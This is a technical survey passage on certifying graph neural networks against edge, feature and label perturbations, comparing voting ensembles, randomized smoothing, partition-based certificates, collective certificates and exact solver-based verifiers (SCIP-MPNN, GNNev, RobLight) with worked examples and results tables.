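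The vote count is pessimistic because it assumes one changed label is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many label changes each model can withstand and combine the results into a certificate for the vote. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, ten models with this information gave a median guarantee 26.5% larger than 1,000 models without it. They did not test the method on graphs.

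### Comparison with a classifier that ignores edges

Edge changes cannot affect a network that classifies each node from its features alone, so its certified accuracy against them equals its clean accuracy at any budget. Gosch and colleagues therefore treat an edge certificate as worthless if its certified accuracy is lower than that network's. The table gives clean accuracies without partitioning, for models trained with 30% of the labels.

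| Graph | Without edges | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

This test is demanding because, on Citeseer, the GCN is less accurate than the edge-free network even before an attack. On Cora-ML, the GCN starts less than five percentage points ahead, so a certificate for it is useful only while the drop in certified accuracy is smaller than that lead.

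ST-GPA narrowly passes the test up to a certain number of changes. In a comparison of three types of GNN, its ensembles for defending against edge poisoning reached a clean accuracy of around 76%, while the edge-free network reaches 74% on Cora-ML and 73% on PubMed.

PGNNCert, a voting certificate from 2025, had lower certified accuracy than the edge-free network on every graph that Gosch and colleagues tried. They ran its published code with 60 parts, because memory limits ruled out many more. PGNNCert also covers changes to nodes and their features, which can harm an edge-free network too, so the comparison counts only against its guarantee for edge changes.

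The same test applies to evasion, where an edge-free network has a certified ratio of 1 against every edge attack. The inductive experiments of 2023 applied it to GPRGNN on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. An attacker needed twice as many edge changes after adversarial training as after ordinary training to push GPRGNN's accuracy below that of an edge-free network.

ST-GPA's added labels and edges help only if linked nodes usually share a class. On synthetic graphs, the benefit began when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class. In Cora, 81% of edges do. Adding edges takes too much computation on large graphs such as ogbn-arxiv, although the label certificate still works there. For simultaneous changes to labels and edges, the smaller graphs allow only about ten parts, too few for a useful guarantee against even one change.

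It is unclear how far the certified budgets fall short of the ensemble's true robustness. Edge changes designed to harm a single GCN had little effect on an ensemble of 800 models, but nobody has yet developed a poisoning attack aimed at such an ensemble.

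## Certificates for any model and for many nodes at once

The evasion certificates for GCNs and PPNP rely on the formulas of those models, so they do not cover others, such as graph attention networks. Voting gives certificates for any model, as it does for poisoned training data, because the proof uses only the votes. For evasion, the votes come from one trained model, which classifies many altered or cut-down copies of the test graph.

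### Voting over randomly altered graphs

Randomized smoothing turns a trained classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. It alters the input at random many times, runs $f$ on every altered copy, and predicts the most frequent class:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_y\ \Pr\big[f(\phi(x))=y\big].$$

Here $x$ lists the entries of $A$, of $X$ or of both, and $\phi(x)$ is a random copy. If two graphs differ in only a few entries, their random copies often look alike, so the graphs' vote shares cannot differ much.

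*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) adds noise to binary data using two probabilities, $p_-$ for turning a 1 into a 0 and $p_+$ for turning a 0 into a 1. Flipping every entry with the same probability would be simpler, but real graphs are too sparse for this. On Cora-ML, a probability of 1% would give each node about 28 random neighbours, while the average node has about six real ones. With $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.00002$, a random copy of Cora-ML loses 40% of its edges but gains only about 79 new ones.

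The attacker also has separate limits, and may add up to $r_a$ ones and delete up to $r_d$ ones anywhere in the graph. To cover any $r$ changes, the certificate must hold for every split with $r_a+r_d=r$.

### From vote shares to a guarantee

Suppose that $f$ assigns 90% of the random copies of a clean graph to class $y$, with $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$, and that the attacker deletes two words from the features. The noise acts on each entry independently, so the copies of the clean and attacked graphs differ in distribution only at those two words. Each word survives the noise in 40% of the clean graph's copies, and the noise restores it in 1% of the attacked graph's copies.

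| Words present in the copy | Probability, clean graph | Probability, attacked graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 1,600 |
| One | 0.48 | 0.0198 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.9801 | 0.37 |

The certificate uses only the 90% vote share of $f$, so it must hold for the least robust classifier with that share. This classifier predicts $y$ mainly on copies that are common for the clean graph and rare for the attacked one. To construct it, we assign copies to $y$ in order of the ratio until their total probability on the clean graph reaches 0.90. The first two rows contribute 0.64, and the remaining 0.26 comes from 72% of the third row. On the attacked graph, these copies have a total probability of $0.0001+0.0198+0.72\cdot0.9801\approx0.73$. This is more than half, so $y$ still wins the vote for any $f$ with this vote share.

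The same calculation gives 0.55 for three deletions and 0.26 for four, so a 90% share certifies up to three deletions. For added words, it gives 0.55 for one and 0.33 for two, so the same share certifies only one addition. Deletions are easier to certify here because the noise itself deletes most words, whereas an added word is present in 40% of the attacked graph's copies and only 1% of the clean graph's.

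In general, the table has $r_a+r_d+1$ rows, one for each number $q$ of the attacked entries that the noise flips in the clean graph. In the row $q=0$, where the noise flips none of them, the ratio is

$$\frac{(1-p_-)^{r_d}\,(1-p_+)^{r_a}}{p_+^{\,r_d}\;p_-^{\,r_a}},$$

and each further flip multiplies it by $p_+p_-/\big((1-p_+)(1-p_-)\big)$. The size of the graph does not appear in these formulas, and neither do the positions of the changed entries. One calculation therefore covers every attack with the same numbers of additions and deletions. In an earlier method with a single flip probability, the number of rows could grow with the square of the input's size. On ImageNet images, Bojchevski and colleagues reduced the time for this calculation from four days to 2.5 milliseconds, with the same certified accuracy.

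With more than two classes, $y$ can win with less than half of the votes. A second version of the certificate therefore compares a lower bound on $y$'s share of the votes with an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The experiments use this version, which usually certifies slightly more nodes.

### Results for features, edges and both

The table shows the average number of feature changes that the method certified per node on a GCN. Each column allows only one kind of change.

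| Flip probabilities | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| $p_+=p_-=0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_+=0.01,\ p_-=0.6$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_+=0.01,\ p_-=0.8$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_+=0,\ p_-=0.8$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate probabilities improve the result for both kinds of change, although the last row has more certified deletions and fewer certified additions. The noise in that row never adds words, so a noisy copy of the clean input cannot contain any of the attacker's words. If the attacker adds four words, at least one of them survives in 59% of the copies, and the least robust classifier could get all of those wrong. No vote share can therefore certify more than three additions in that row.

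Robustness is harder to certify against edge changes than against feature changes, and added edges are the hardest case. Bojchevski and colleagues attribute this to the low degree of most nodes, since a few new edges to nodes of another class can outweigh the existing ones. APPNP was more robust to edge changes than a GCN or a graph attention network, though none of the three was very robust to them. The graph attention network was the most robust to feature changes.

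Considerably more nodes were certified against deletions when the noise only deleted edges. Like the GCN certificate for edge deletions, this guarantee also covers edges that an attacker has already added to the observed graph.

The method handles simultaneous changes to edges and features by using separate flip probabilities and limits for each matrix. Combining the rows of the two tables gives $(r_a^A+r_d^A+1)(r_a^X+r_d^X+1)$ cases, which is still manageable for limits below 100. On Cora-ML, the guarantees were slightly weaker than for one kind of change alone, and additions were again especially hard to certify.

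The method also applies to whole graphs. Using the GIN model with $p_+=0.2$ and $p_-=0.4$, it certified a large share of the molecules in MUTAG against both added and deleted edges.

Bojchevski and colleagues also compared smoothing with both 2019 certificates, limiting only the total number of changes. Smoothing did slightly better than the GCN feature certificate on deletions and worse on additions. It certified many more nodes than the PPNP edge certificate under edge deletion. They tested only 50 nodes and left out additions, because the PPNP certificate took more than 12 hours on them. The comparison favours smoothing, because the PPNP certificate has to use its relaxation when there is a total limit without local budgets. The certified models also differ, because the 2019 methods certify the original network and smoothing certifies the vote.

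### The price of smoothing

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not $f$ itself, so anyone who wants its protection has to run the network thousands of times for each prediction. The network also has to classify noisy graphs well, so Bojchevski and colleagues train it on randomly altered copies. On Cora-ML, the feature noise in their main experiments changed accuracy by at most 2%, but accuracy fell as they increased the edge noise.

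There are too many possible copies to compute the exact vote share. The method draws 1,000 copies to find the winning class, then another million to estimate that class's share, and uses a lower confidence bound on the share. At 99% confidence, a certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. For 1,000 nodes certified separately, this allows up to ten false certificates on average.

The number of samples also limits how many changes the method can certify. With $p_+=0$ and $p_-=0.8$, certifying $r$ deletions requires a vote share above $1-0.5\cdot0.8^r$. If the model assigns all 1,000 copies to the same class, the 99% lower bound on the share is 0.9954, enough for 21 deletions. With a million copies, the same unanimous result would be enough for 51. Sampling takes most of the running time. Certifying all test nodes of Cora-ML took just under 25 minutes, or about half a second per node.

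Smoothing has no local budget. The calculation depends only on the total numbers of additions and deletions, so it must cover an attacker who makes all the changes at one node. Bojchevski and colleagues describe this as protection against a stronger attacker, but a node may fail certification because of an attack that a realistic limit per node would rule out.

### Fixed votes from a divided graph

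With random noise, one changed edge can affect every copy of the graph. Dividing the graph into parts limits how many votes a change can affect, and the resulting guarantee has no chance of error. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this for graph classification. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed number that looks random, to sort the edges into 30 groups by the IDs of their end nodes. Each subgraph keeps all nodes and features but only one group of edges. The model classifies each subgraph, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

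An edge's group depends only on its end nodes, so adding or deleting one edge does not move any other edge to a different group. Each edge change therefore affects one vote, and the vote gap gives a bound as it does for the poisoning ensembles. With 23 votes to 7, for example, the prediction is safe against seven edge changes, or eight if ties go to the predicted class.

Xia and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without information about the model, because there is some model whose vote would change on every altered subgraph. With 30 subgraphs, the bound cannot exceed 15 changes.

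For feature attacks, each subgraph instead keeps all the edges and the features of only one group of nodes. Rewriting all of a node's features then affects only one vote. Combining the two divisions protects against both kinds of attack but requires $30\cdot30=900$ subgraphs. Each edge change or altered node affects 30 of them, so the limit is again 15 changes. The model also has less information, since each subgraph contains only about a thirtieth of the edges and a thirtieth of the nodes' features.

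On eight datasets, GNNCert had higher certified accuracy against edge changes than three smoothing methods in most cases. It also took less time to test, 22 seconds on NCI1 compared with 920 for the method of Bojchevski and colleagues, because it uses 30 subgraphs instead of 1,000 random copies. Without an attack, its accuracy was at most 3% lower than an ordinary model's on six datasets and up to 15% lower on the other two.

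This comparison puts sparsity-aware smoothing at a disadvantage because Xia and colleagues set both flip probabilities to 0.3, which removes the benefit of having two. On MUTAG, this noise adds more than 30 random edges to a typical molecule of 17 atoms. The network used for smoothing reached only 68% accuracy, compared with 92% for the one used in GNNCert. The comparison therefore does not show how well smoothing would perform with a much smaller $p_+$.

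### Extending the division to nodes

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extends the method to node classification and to attackers who can also insert or delete nodes. Its edge-centric version divides the edges among subgraphs as GNNCert does and keeps all features in every subgraph. A node with no edges in a subgraph cannot influence any other node there, so changing the features of a node with five edges affects at most five of another node's votes.

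This count protects poorly against a fake account that follows 500 users, because its 500 edges could affect every subgraph. The node-centric version replaces each undirected edge with two directed ones and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. The fake account can then send information to other nodes in only one subgraph, so it affects at most one vote, however many edges it has.

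For node classification, the guarantee covers feature changes only at nodes other than the target. The proofs show only that an altered node has little influence on other nodes, but the target's own features are present in every subgraph, so an attacker who changes them can affect all the votes at once. For whole graphs, the argument also requires leaving isolated nodes out of the final pooling step, and Li and Wang describe how the node-centric version does this.

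The reported certified accuracies are about 70% for nodes at 200 changes and about 60% for graphs at 10. On PROTEINS, AGNNCert certified graphs against up to 15 combined edge and feature changes, compared with seven for GNNCert. Against inserted nodes with five edges each, the node-centric version did much better than a smoothing method designed for this attack. Testing on Cora-ML took about 7 seconds, compared with 1,658 for that smoothing method and 0.01 for a plain GCN. On an Amazon product graph with 2.4 million nodes, dividing the graph into 80 parts lowered accuracy from 72% to 68% and raised testing time from 1.1 to 107 seconds.

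The figure of 200 changes is less impressive than it looks. It requires a gap of at least 400 votes, and so at least 400 subgraphs. A node with six edges has no neighbours in at least 394 of them, so nearly all its votes depend only on its own features. The ensemble then behaves much like a network that ignores edges, and the changes covered by the proofs cannot affect such a network.

Without an attack, the edge-centric version classified 70% of nodes correctly on Cora-ML and 65% on Citeseer. The edge-free networks of Gosch and colleagues reached 74% and 70% with the same share of labels, though on different splits. AGNNCert's guarantees are therefore of doubtful value on these two graphs. On PubMed, the edge-centric version did better than the edge-free networks, at 81% compared with 73%. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and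 colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to poisoned training graphs with PGNNCert.

### One perturbed graph for all nodes

Smoothing and most other node-level certificates cover one prediction at a time, so the number of certified nodes is a pessimistic guarantee for the whole graph. The collective certificate of Schuchardt and colleagues combines single-node certificates, given that the attacker must choose one perturbed graph for all predictions.

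Suppose nodes $u$ and $v$ are each certified against two feature changes but not against three, and the attacker has a global budget of four. Neither node is certified at that budget, so the simple count is zero. But if the features that influence $u$ and those that influence $v$ belong to different nodes, changing both predictions takes at least six feature changes, so at least one prediction stays the same.

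A prediction's receptive field is the set of nodes whose data can influence it. If the receptive fields of several predictions overlap, the attacker can save budget by making changes in the overlap. In the table, each field contains two nodes, and in the overlapping case both fields share the neighbour $s$.

| Receptive fields | Global budget | Local budget | Simple count | Collective count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
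| $\{u,s\}$ and $\{v,w\}$ | 4 | None | 0 | 1 |
| $\{u,s\}$ and $\{v,s\}$ | 4 | None | 0 | 0 |
| $\{u,s\}$ and $\{v,s\}$ | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{u,s\}$ and $\{v,s\}$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, three changes at $s$ may be enough to alter both predictions. In the third, the attacker can make only two changes at $s$, which leaves one more for either $u$ or $v$. In the last, at most two changes can reach each prediction, so both are safe. The collective certificate can apply this local budget even if the single-node certificates have none, as with smoothing.

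The general problem is a mixed-integer linear program. Let $b_m$ be the number of feature changes at node $m$, and let $\psi^{(n)}_m$ be 1 if node $m$ is in the receptive field of node $n$ and 0 otherwise. Let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes against which node $n$ has no certificate, which is three in the example. For a set $T$ of target nodes, the certificate computes

$$\min_{b,\,t}\ |T|-\sum_{n\in T}t_n$$

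subject to

$$\sum_m\psi^{(n)}_m b_m\ge p_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le Q,\qquad 0\le b_m\le q\ \text{ for every } m,$$

where each $b_m$ is a whole number and each $t_n$ is 0 or 1. Setting $t_n$ to 1 counts the prediction for $n$ as lost, which the first constraint allows only if at least $p_n$ changes fall within its receptive field. The other two constraints are the global and local budgets. The minimum is the number of predictions guaranteed to survive.

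The program can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls. A binary variable $a_m$ marks whether the attacker controls node $m$, the local constraint becomes $b_m\le a_m q$, and the sum of the $a_m$ has an upper limit. Edge changes work in the same way, with a variable for each edge. If the attacker can make several kinds of change, the program replaces the single number $p_n$ with a list of the smallest uncertified combinations, such as three deleted words alone, or one deleted word with one deleted edge.

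The certificate counts changes without identifying them, so it does not account for conflicts between attacks, where one can require an edge that another requires to be absent. Its improvement comes entirely from the budgets and the limited receptive fields. When the input is a smoothing certificate, Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the vote shares and receptive fields alone cannot give a better collective guarantee.

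### How much the shared graph helps

Solving the program exactly took up to 94 hours on Cora, even for small budgets. In practice, Schuchardt and colleagues let all variables take fractional values, which makes the program linear. With this relaxation, the attacker in the first row of the table above could use the fourth change to break a third of the second prediction, and the bound would be $2-4/3\approx0.67$. The number of surviving predictions must be whole, so at least one still survives. On Cora, the relaxation reduced the certified ratio by at most 4.3% wherever they could compute both versions.

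The next table gives their average certifiable budgets for GCNs. Reuters and WebKB are graphs they built from text collections. All rows use smoothing except the second, which uses the 2019 feature certificate with at most 21 additions per node.

| Graph | Feature changes | Node by node | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Deletions | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Citeseer, 2019 certificate | Additions | 17.12 | 971.36 |
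| Reuters | Deletions | 6.54 | 265.62 |
| WebKB | Deletions | 8.08 | 309.32 |

The first row is the source of the paper's headline claim of a rise "from 7 to 351" certifiable feature changes. The figure is correct, but it does not mean that a typical node withstands 351 changes. It is an average of the global budgets $r$, weighted by the certified ratio $\omega(r)$ at each budget:

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r\omega(r)}.$$

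A small share of nodes that remains certified at very large budgets can raise this average considerably. Suppose all nodes are certified for budgets up to 10, only 10% for budgets from there up to 1,000, and none beyond that. The average is about 455, although 90% of the nodes have no guarantee at that budget. The collective certificate produces such long tails because the attacker has to spread changes over the whole graph to reach every receptive field.

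Schuchardt and colleagues let the attacker delete both features and edges on Cora-ML. The simple count certified at least half of the nodes for up to 6 feature deletions, and the collective certificate did so for up to 39. A local budget of one edge deletion per node more than doubled the certified ratio at a global budget of 1,000 edge deletions. When they also limited how many nodes the attacker controls, the certified ratio stopped falling once the global budget was large enough, because the other limits then determined how many predictions the attacker could affect.

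For feature deletions, the linear program took 0.29 seconds on Citeseer and 336 seconds on PubMed, not counting the time to compute the single-node certificates. If those certificates come from smoothing, each needs a stricter confidence level, because the collective result is valid only if all of them are. With $N$ nodes, allowing each certificate an error probability of $0.01/N$ gives the collective result a confidence of 99%.

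Models with large receptive fields benefit less. PageRank can connect a target to almost the whole graph, so for APPNP, Schuchardt and colleagues kept only the 64 largest weights in each row of the PageRank matrix. They also used smoothing noise that never adds edges, because added edges would extend the receptive fields.

The method loses its advantage in a similar way when an attacker can add edges. A two-layer GCN normally uses only nodes up to two steps away, but one new edge can bring any distant node into that range. The receptive field must include every node that some admissible graph could bring within reach, so it covers the whole graph. The collective certificate then guarantees no more predictions than the simple count.

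## Exact verification with constraint solvers

Exact verifiers encode the network's whole computation as constraints, with the edges as unknowns. A general-purpose solver then either finds a graph within the attack budget that changes the prediction or proves that none exists, so given enough time it determines whether each node is robust. This certifies the network itself, whereas smoothing and voting work for any model but certify only the vote.

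Hojny and colleagues built SCIP-MPNN, an exact solver-based verifier for edge changes. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) followed with GNNev in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) present RobLight in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*. RobLight solves the same problem with its own search instead of a constraint solver.

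### The network as a list of constraints

All three tools verify message-passing networks of the GraphSAGE type. In the simplest version, each layer computes

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_1h_v^{(k-1)}+W_2\sum_{u\to v}h_u^{(k-1)}+b\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all nodes $u$ with an edge to $v$. Unlike a GCN, this network has no weights that depend on degrees. Deleting an edge therefore removes one term from one sum in each layer and leaves the other terms' weights alone.

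When the graph can vary, the sum runs over every possible neighbour, and each term becomes $A_{uv}h_u$, where $A_{uv}$ is a binary variable if the edge is fragile. Neither this product nor the ReLU is linear, but linear constraints can express both exactly if each hidden value has a known range.

Suppose that a hidden value $h$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$. The product $p=Ah$ then satisfies

$$\ell A\le p\le uA,\qquad h-u(1-A)\le p\le h-\ell(1-A).$$

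If $A=0$, the first pair of inequalities forces $p$ to be 0. If $A=1$, the second pair forces $p$ to equal $h$. Constraints of this kind, in which a binary variable switches a bound on or off, are called big-M constraints. For a ReLU with input $z$ between $\ell<0$ and $u>0$, a second binary variable $\sigma$ records whether the unit is on:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\sigma,\qquad h\le z-\ell(1-\sigma).$$

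The result is a mixed-integer linear program whose minimum is the exact worst-case margin. The solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values and solves the resulting linear program. It then picks one binary variable, solves the program with that variable fixed at 0 and again at 1, and repeats this with the remaining variables. Once all binary variables are fixed, the solution corresponds to an actual graph with exact ReLU outputs. The branch-and-bound method for GCNs instead splits ranges of continuous weights and can end at a matrix that doesn't correspond to any graph.

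When $\sigma$ can take fractional values, the ReLU constraints describe the same triangle as in the 2019 feature certificate, so the solver starts from a relaxation much like the earlier ones. How tight it is depends on the ranges of the variables. If $A=0.5$ and $h=1$, the true product $Ah$ is 0.5. With a range of −2 to 3 for $h$, the constraints allow the product variable $p$ to take any value from −0.5 to 1.5, while a range of 0 to 2 narrows this to 0 to 1.

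### Why budgets and joint changes are easy to state

For a fragile edge, the number of changes is $A_{uv}$ if the clean graph lacks the edge and $1-A_{uv}$ if it contains the edge. The global budget limits the sum of these terms over all fragile edges, and each local budget limits the sum over the edges that enter one node. Each budget is therefore one linear constraint. The linear program for PPNP could not count changes this directly, because it represented an edge only by the amount of traffic on it.

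Feature changes can be encoded in the same way, by treating the entries of $X$ as variables and setting a budget on flips or, as in GNNev, a permitted range for each feature of each node. The same program can then include edge changes, feature changes and both kinds of budget.

The program is hard to solve because it is large. An average graph in Enzymes has 33 nodes and so 528 possible undirected edges. A network with two ReLU layers of 16 units adds as many as 1,056 binary variables for the ReLUs, and each binary variable can double the number of cases.

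Attacks that change both edges and features add further products of variables. If the features are fixed, the first layer multiplies $A_{uv}$ by constants, so the products there are already linear. If the features can also vary, both published encodings need an extra variable for each pair of fragile edge and feature. On Cora, which has 1,433 features, 100 fragile edges would add 143,300 variables.

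None of the three tools has a reported test with edge and feature changes at the same time:

| Tool | Aggregation | Layers tested | Changes tested on nodes | Changes tested on whole graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP-MPNN | Sum | 2 for nodes, 3 for graphs | Deleted edges | Added and deleted edges |
| GNNev | Sum, max, mean | 3 | Deleted edges, a sample of added edges, single features | Deleted edges, a sample of added edges |
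| RobLight | Sum, max, mean | 4 | Deleted edges | Added and deleted edges |

GNNev supports joint changes to edges and features. The encoding behind SCIP-MPNN does too, although Liu and colleagues note that SCIP-MPNN's interface does not accept feature changes. They also write that SCIP-MPNN does not implement added edges, but Hojny and colleagues include added edges in their graph experiments. RobLight can also handle added edges in node classification, but it does not support feature changes.

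### NP-complete even for one fixed network

Lu and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, even for a fixed two-layer network. The problem is in NP because one run of the network is enough to check a proposed attack. They prove hardness by reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the positive integers $s_1,\dots,s_n$ add up to a target $t$.

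The reduction turns the integers into a small graph. A node $v$ with feature 0 has incoming edges from $n$ nodes with features $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and from one more node with feature $-t$. The attacker may delete up to $n$ of these $n+1$ edges. The first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(S)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the features that still reach $v$. The second layer adds the two to get $|S|$, the score of class 2. The score of class 1 is always ½.

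Since all the features are integers, class 1 wins only if $S=0$. At least one edge survives, so the attacker can reach $S=0$ only by keeping the edge from the node with feature $-t$ and edges whose integers add up to $t$. With the integers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, the clean sum is 5 and the network predicts class 2. Deleting the edge from the node with feature 5 brings the sum to 0 and changes the prediction. With a target of 10, no set of deletions makes $S=0$, so the prediction is robust.

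The same argument works for mean aggregation if all features are multiplied by $n+1$, so that every non-zero mean is at least 1. For max aggregation, the proof uses a network that grows with the number of integers, so it does not show hardness for a fixed network.

Exact certification with local budgets alone is easy for PPNP but hard for these networks. For PPNP, the attacker always wants the average to be as low as possible, so ranking each node's edges works, and only the global budget makes the problem hard. In the subset-sum construction, the attacker has to reach exactly zero, and ranking the edges can't achieve that. All the fragile edges enter the same node, so a local budget of $n$ gives the same problem as a global budget of $n$.

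The PageRank result is stronger in two other respects. First, it shows W[1]-hardness with the budget as the parameter, whereas the budget in the subset-sum proof grows with the number of edges, so that proof does not apply to small budgets. Second, subset-sum is easy when the integers are small, because dynamic programming can list every reachable total, so the hard cases need features with many digits, which word indicators do not have.

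### SCIP-MPNN: using the budgets to tighten the ranges

The simplest way to bound a hidden value is to assume that the attacker can choose all of a node's neighbours. Hojny and colleagues instead start from the clean neighbours and allow only as many changes as the local budget $b_v$ permits. If $\ell_u$ is the lowest contribution that node $u$ can make to a unit at $v$, adding the edge from $u$ changes the unit's lower bound by $\ell_u$, and removing it changes the bound by $-\ell_u$. The method applies the $b_v$ changes that lower the bound most. An analogous calculation gives the upper bound.

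In one example, a graph has six nodes with one feature each. Node 0 receives values from itself, node 1 and node 2, and the attacker may make three changes. If the budget is ignored, the range for node 0 in the next layer is −9 to 9. With the budget, the worst the attacker can do is remove node 2 and add nodes 3 and 4, so the range shrinks to −4 to 9.

The solver can tighten the range again during the search. Suppose it has already fixed four edges in the current branch by removing node 1, keeping node 2, leaving node 3 out and adding node 4. The removal and the addition use two changes from the budget, which leaves one, and the range becomes −1 to 4. The tighter bounds hold only in this branch, so SCIP-MPNN adds them as local constraints.

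In the tests on Enzymes and MUTAG, the networks had three layers of 16 hidden units, and the attacker could add and delete undirected edges. The local budgets followed the formula of Jin and colleagues, with strengths $s$ of 2, 3 and 4, and the global budget ranged from 1% to 10% of the graph's edges. The table gives the number of Enzymes tasks solved, with a limit of two hours per task. Each task covers one graph at one global budget. SCIP is an open-source solver, and Gurobi is commercial.

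| Strength $s$ | Tasks | SCIP, simple ranges | SCIP, budget-based ranges | Gurobi, budget-based ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,915 | 5,579 | 5,831 | 5,895 |
| 3 | 5,855 | 4,149 | 4,977 | 5,524 |
| 4 | 5,901 | 3,003 | 4,012 | 5,290 |

At $s=2$, the budget-based ranges reduced SCIP's average time from 606 to 231 seconds, and Gurobi took an average of 75 seconds. At $s=4$ with budget-based ranges, SCIP averaged 2,802 seconds and Gurobi averaged 1,373.

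Tighter ranges help mainly when the prediction is robust and the solver has to rule out every attack. On MUTAG at $s=2$, only 44 of 1,589 tasks were robust, and Gurobi took 35 seconds with the simple ranges and 60 with the tighter ones. Very tight ranges can take more time to compute than they save. For the 44 robust tasks, a standard method that solves linear programs for each variable took an average of 6,045 seconds per task and reduced SCIP's solving time only from 336 to 332 seconds. Tightening the ranges during the search worked better on these tasks, averaging 238 seconds, but gave no overall gain on Enzymes.

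Node classification was much easier. With two layers, a global budget of ten deletions and a local budget of five, SCIP-MPNN solved the verification problem for every node of Cora and Citeseer, taking less than half a second per node on average. It found 82% of the nodes robust on Cora and 88% on Citeseer. Hojny and colleagues did not allow added edges, because they would give the attacker too many graphs to choose from.

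These shares overstate robustness because each task compares the predicted class with only one other class, the next in numerical order. An attack might still change a passing node's prediction to one of the remaining classes. MUTAG has only two classes, so its test covers every alternative.

Exactness also depends on the solver working correctly. A bug in Gurobi, since fixed, made it report several tasks as infeasible even though SCIP had found solutions to them. After a small change to the constraints to avoid the bug, Gurobi often returned solutions that violated some constraints by more than the permitted tolerance. Hojny and colleagues excluded all tasks on which the solvers disagreed, including 291 of the 1,880 MUTAG tasks at $s=2$.

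### GNNev: adding one layer at a time

GNNev also covers networks that take the maximum or the mean over a node's neighbours. The mean needs an extra variable for the number of neighbours, because each changed edge changes the divisor. For the maximum, GNNev uses a constraint type built into Gurobi. The published encoding gives a missing neighbour the value 0, so it is exact for the maximum only if no real neighbour has a negative value. This is always true after a ReLU, and in the first layer it is true for features such as word indicators.

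Liu and colleagues derive the tightest possible ranges for both the maximum and the mean. In their example, a node has one fixed neighbour with a value between 0 and 1, and two neighbours that the attacker can delete, with ranges 2 to 3 and 3 to 5. The attacker can also add either of two other nodes as neighbours, with ranges −3 to 4 and −2 to 2, but may make only one change in total. Ignoring this budget gives a range of −3 to 5 for the maximum and −1.67 to 3.33 for the mean. Accounting for it narrows the ranges to 2 to 5 for the maximum and 0.5 to 3.25 for the mean.

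The other new idea is to build the program backwards. GNNev first includes only the last layer and lets that layer's hidden inputs vary freely within their ranges. If no attack exists under these looser constraints, the prediction is robust and the solver can stop. Otherwise GNNev adds the previous layer and tries again, continuing back to the first layer if necessary. An attack that satisfies the constraints for all layers is real.

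In node classification, the early steps are small because they involve only the target's direct neighbours. On Cora and Citeseer, the method lowered the average time by 4% to 24% across the three kinds of aggregation. It saves less in graph classification, where every layer contains every node.

The comparison of GNNev and SCIP-MPNN used three-layer networks with sum aggregation, attacks that delete edges, and a limit of 300 seconds per task. Both tools used Gurobi, and each task had one rival class, as in the earlier tests.

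| Dataset | Tasks | Global budget | Solved by SCIP-MPNN | Solved by GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10 | 2,706 | 2,708 |
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 10 | 3,307 | 3,308 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 2 | 167 | 185 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 10 | 70 | 136 |
| Enzymes | 600 | 2 | 491 | 495 |
| Enzymes | 600 | 10 | 20 | 210 |
| Enzymes | 600 | 50 | 20 | 544 |

On Cora, GNNev took 5 to 8 seconds on average and SCIP-MPNN about 14. The results on Enzymes show that a larger budget can make a task easier, because an attack is quick to find when many exist. With 50 deletions allowed, only two of the graphs that GNNev solved were robust. Tasks are hardest at intermediate budgets, where attacks are rare or need slightly more changes than the budget allows.

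The ranges of possible hidden values widen with depth. On Cora with sum aggregation, the average gap between a value's lower and upper bounds was 0.58 in the first layer, 7.5 in the second and 92 in the third. This growth helps explain why deeper networks are so much harder to verify.

In the tests with added edges, the attacker could choose only from a random sample of missing edges, one pointing to each node in node classification and three in graph classification. GNNev solved all of these tasks on Cora and on two fraud-detection graphs, Amazon and Yelp. Its verdicts are exact for the sampled edges but do not cover any others.

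Liu and colleagues verified 1,000 nodes in each of the Amazon and Yelp datasets. They chose them from the correctly classified nodes that had between 2 and 200 nodes within three steps. Amazon has about 29 edges per node, so this choice probably favours unusually isolated accounts. For networks with mean aggregation, changing a single feature within its observed range altered up to 76% of the predictions. Varying the username's length between 1 and 10 characters was enough to change the prediction for 29% of the Amazon nodes.

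### RobLight: fast tests inside a search

RobLight treats every fragile edge as undecided at first and then repeats three steps:

1. Set all undecided edges to their clean state and run the network. If the prediction changes, this graph is an attack.
2. Otherwise, compute bounds on the class scores that hold however the undecided edges turn out. If the predicted class stays ahead of every rival, this part of the search contains no attack.
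3. Otherwise, pick an undecided edge and search twice, first with the edge changed and one unit less of budget, then with the edge in its clean state.

When the budget reaches zero, the first step alone gives the answer. The two tests are fast but often inconclusive, and the search makes the overall result exact.

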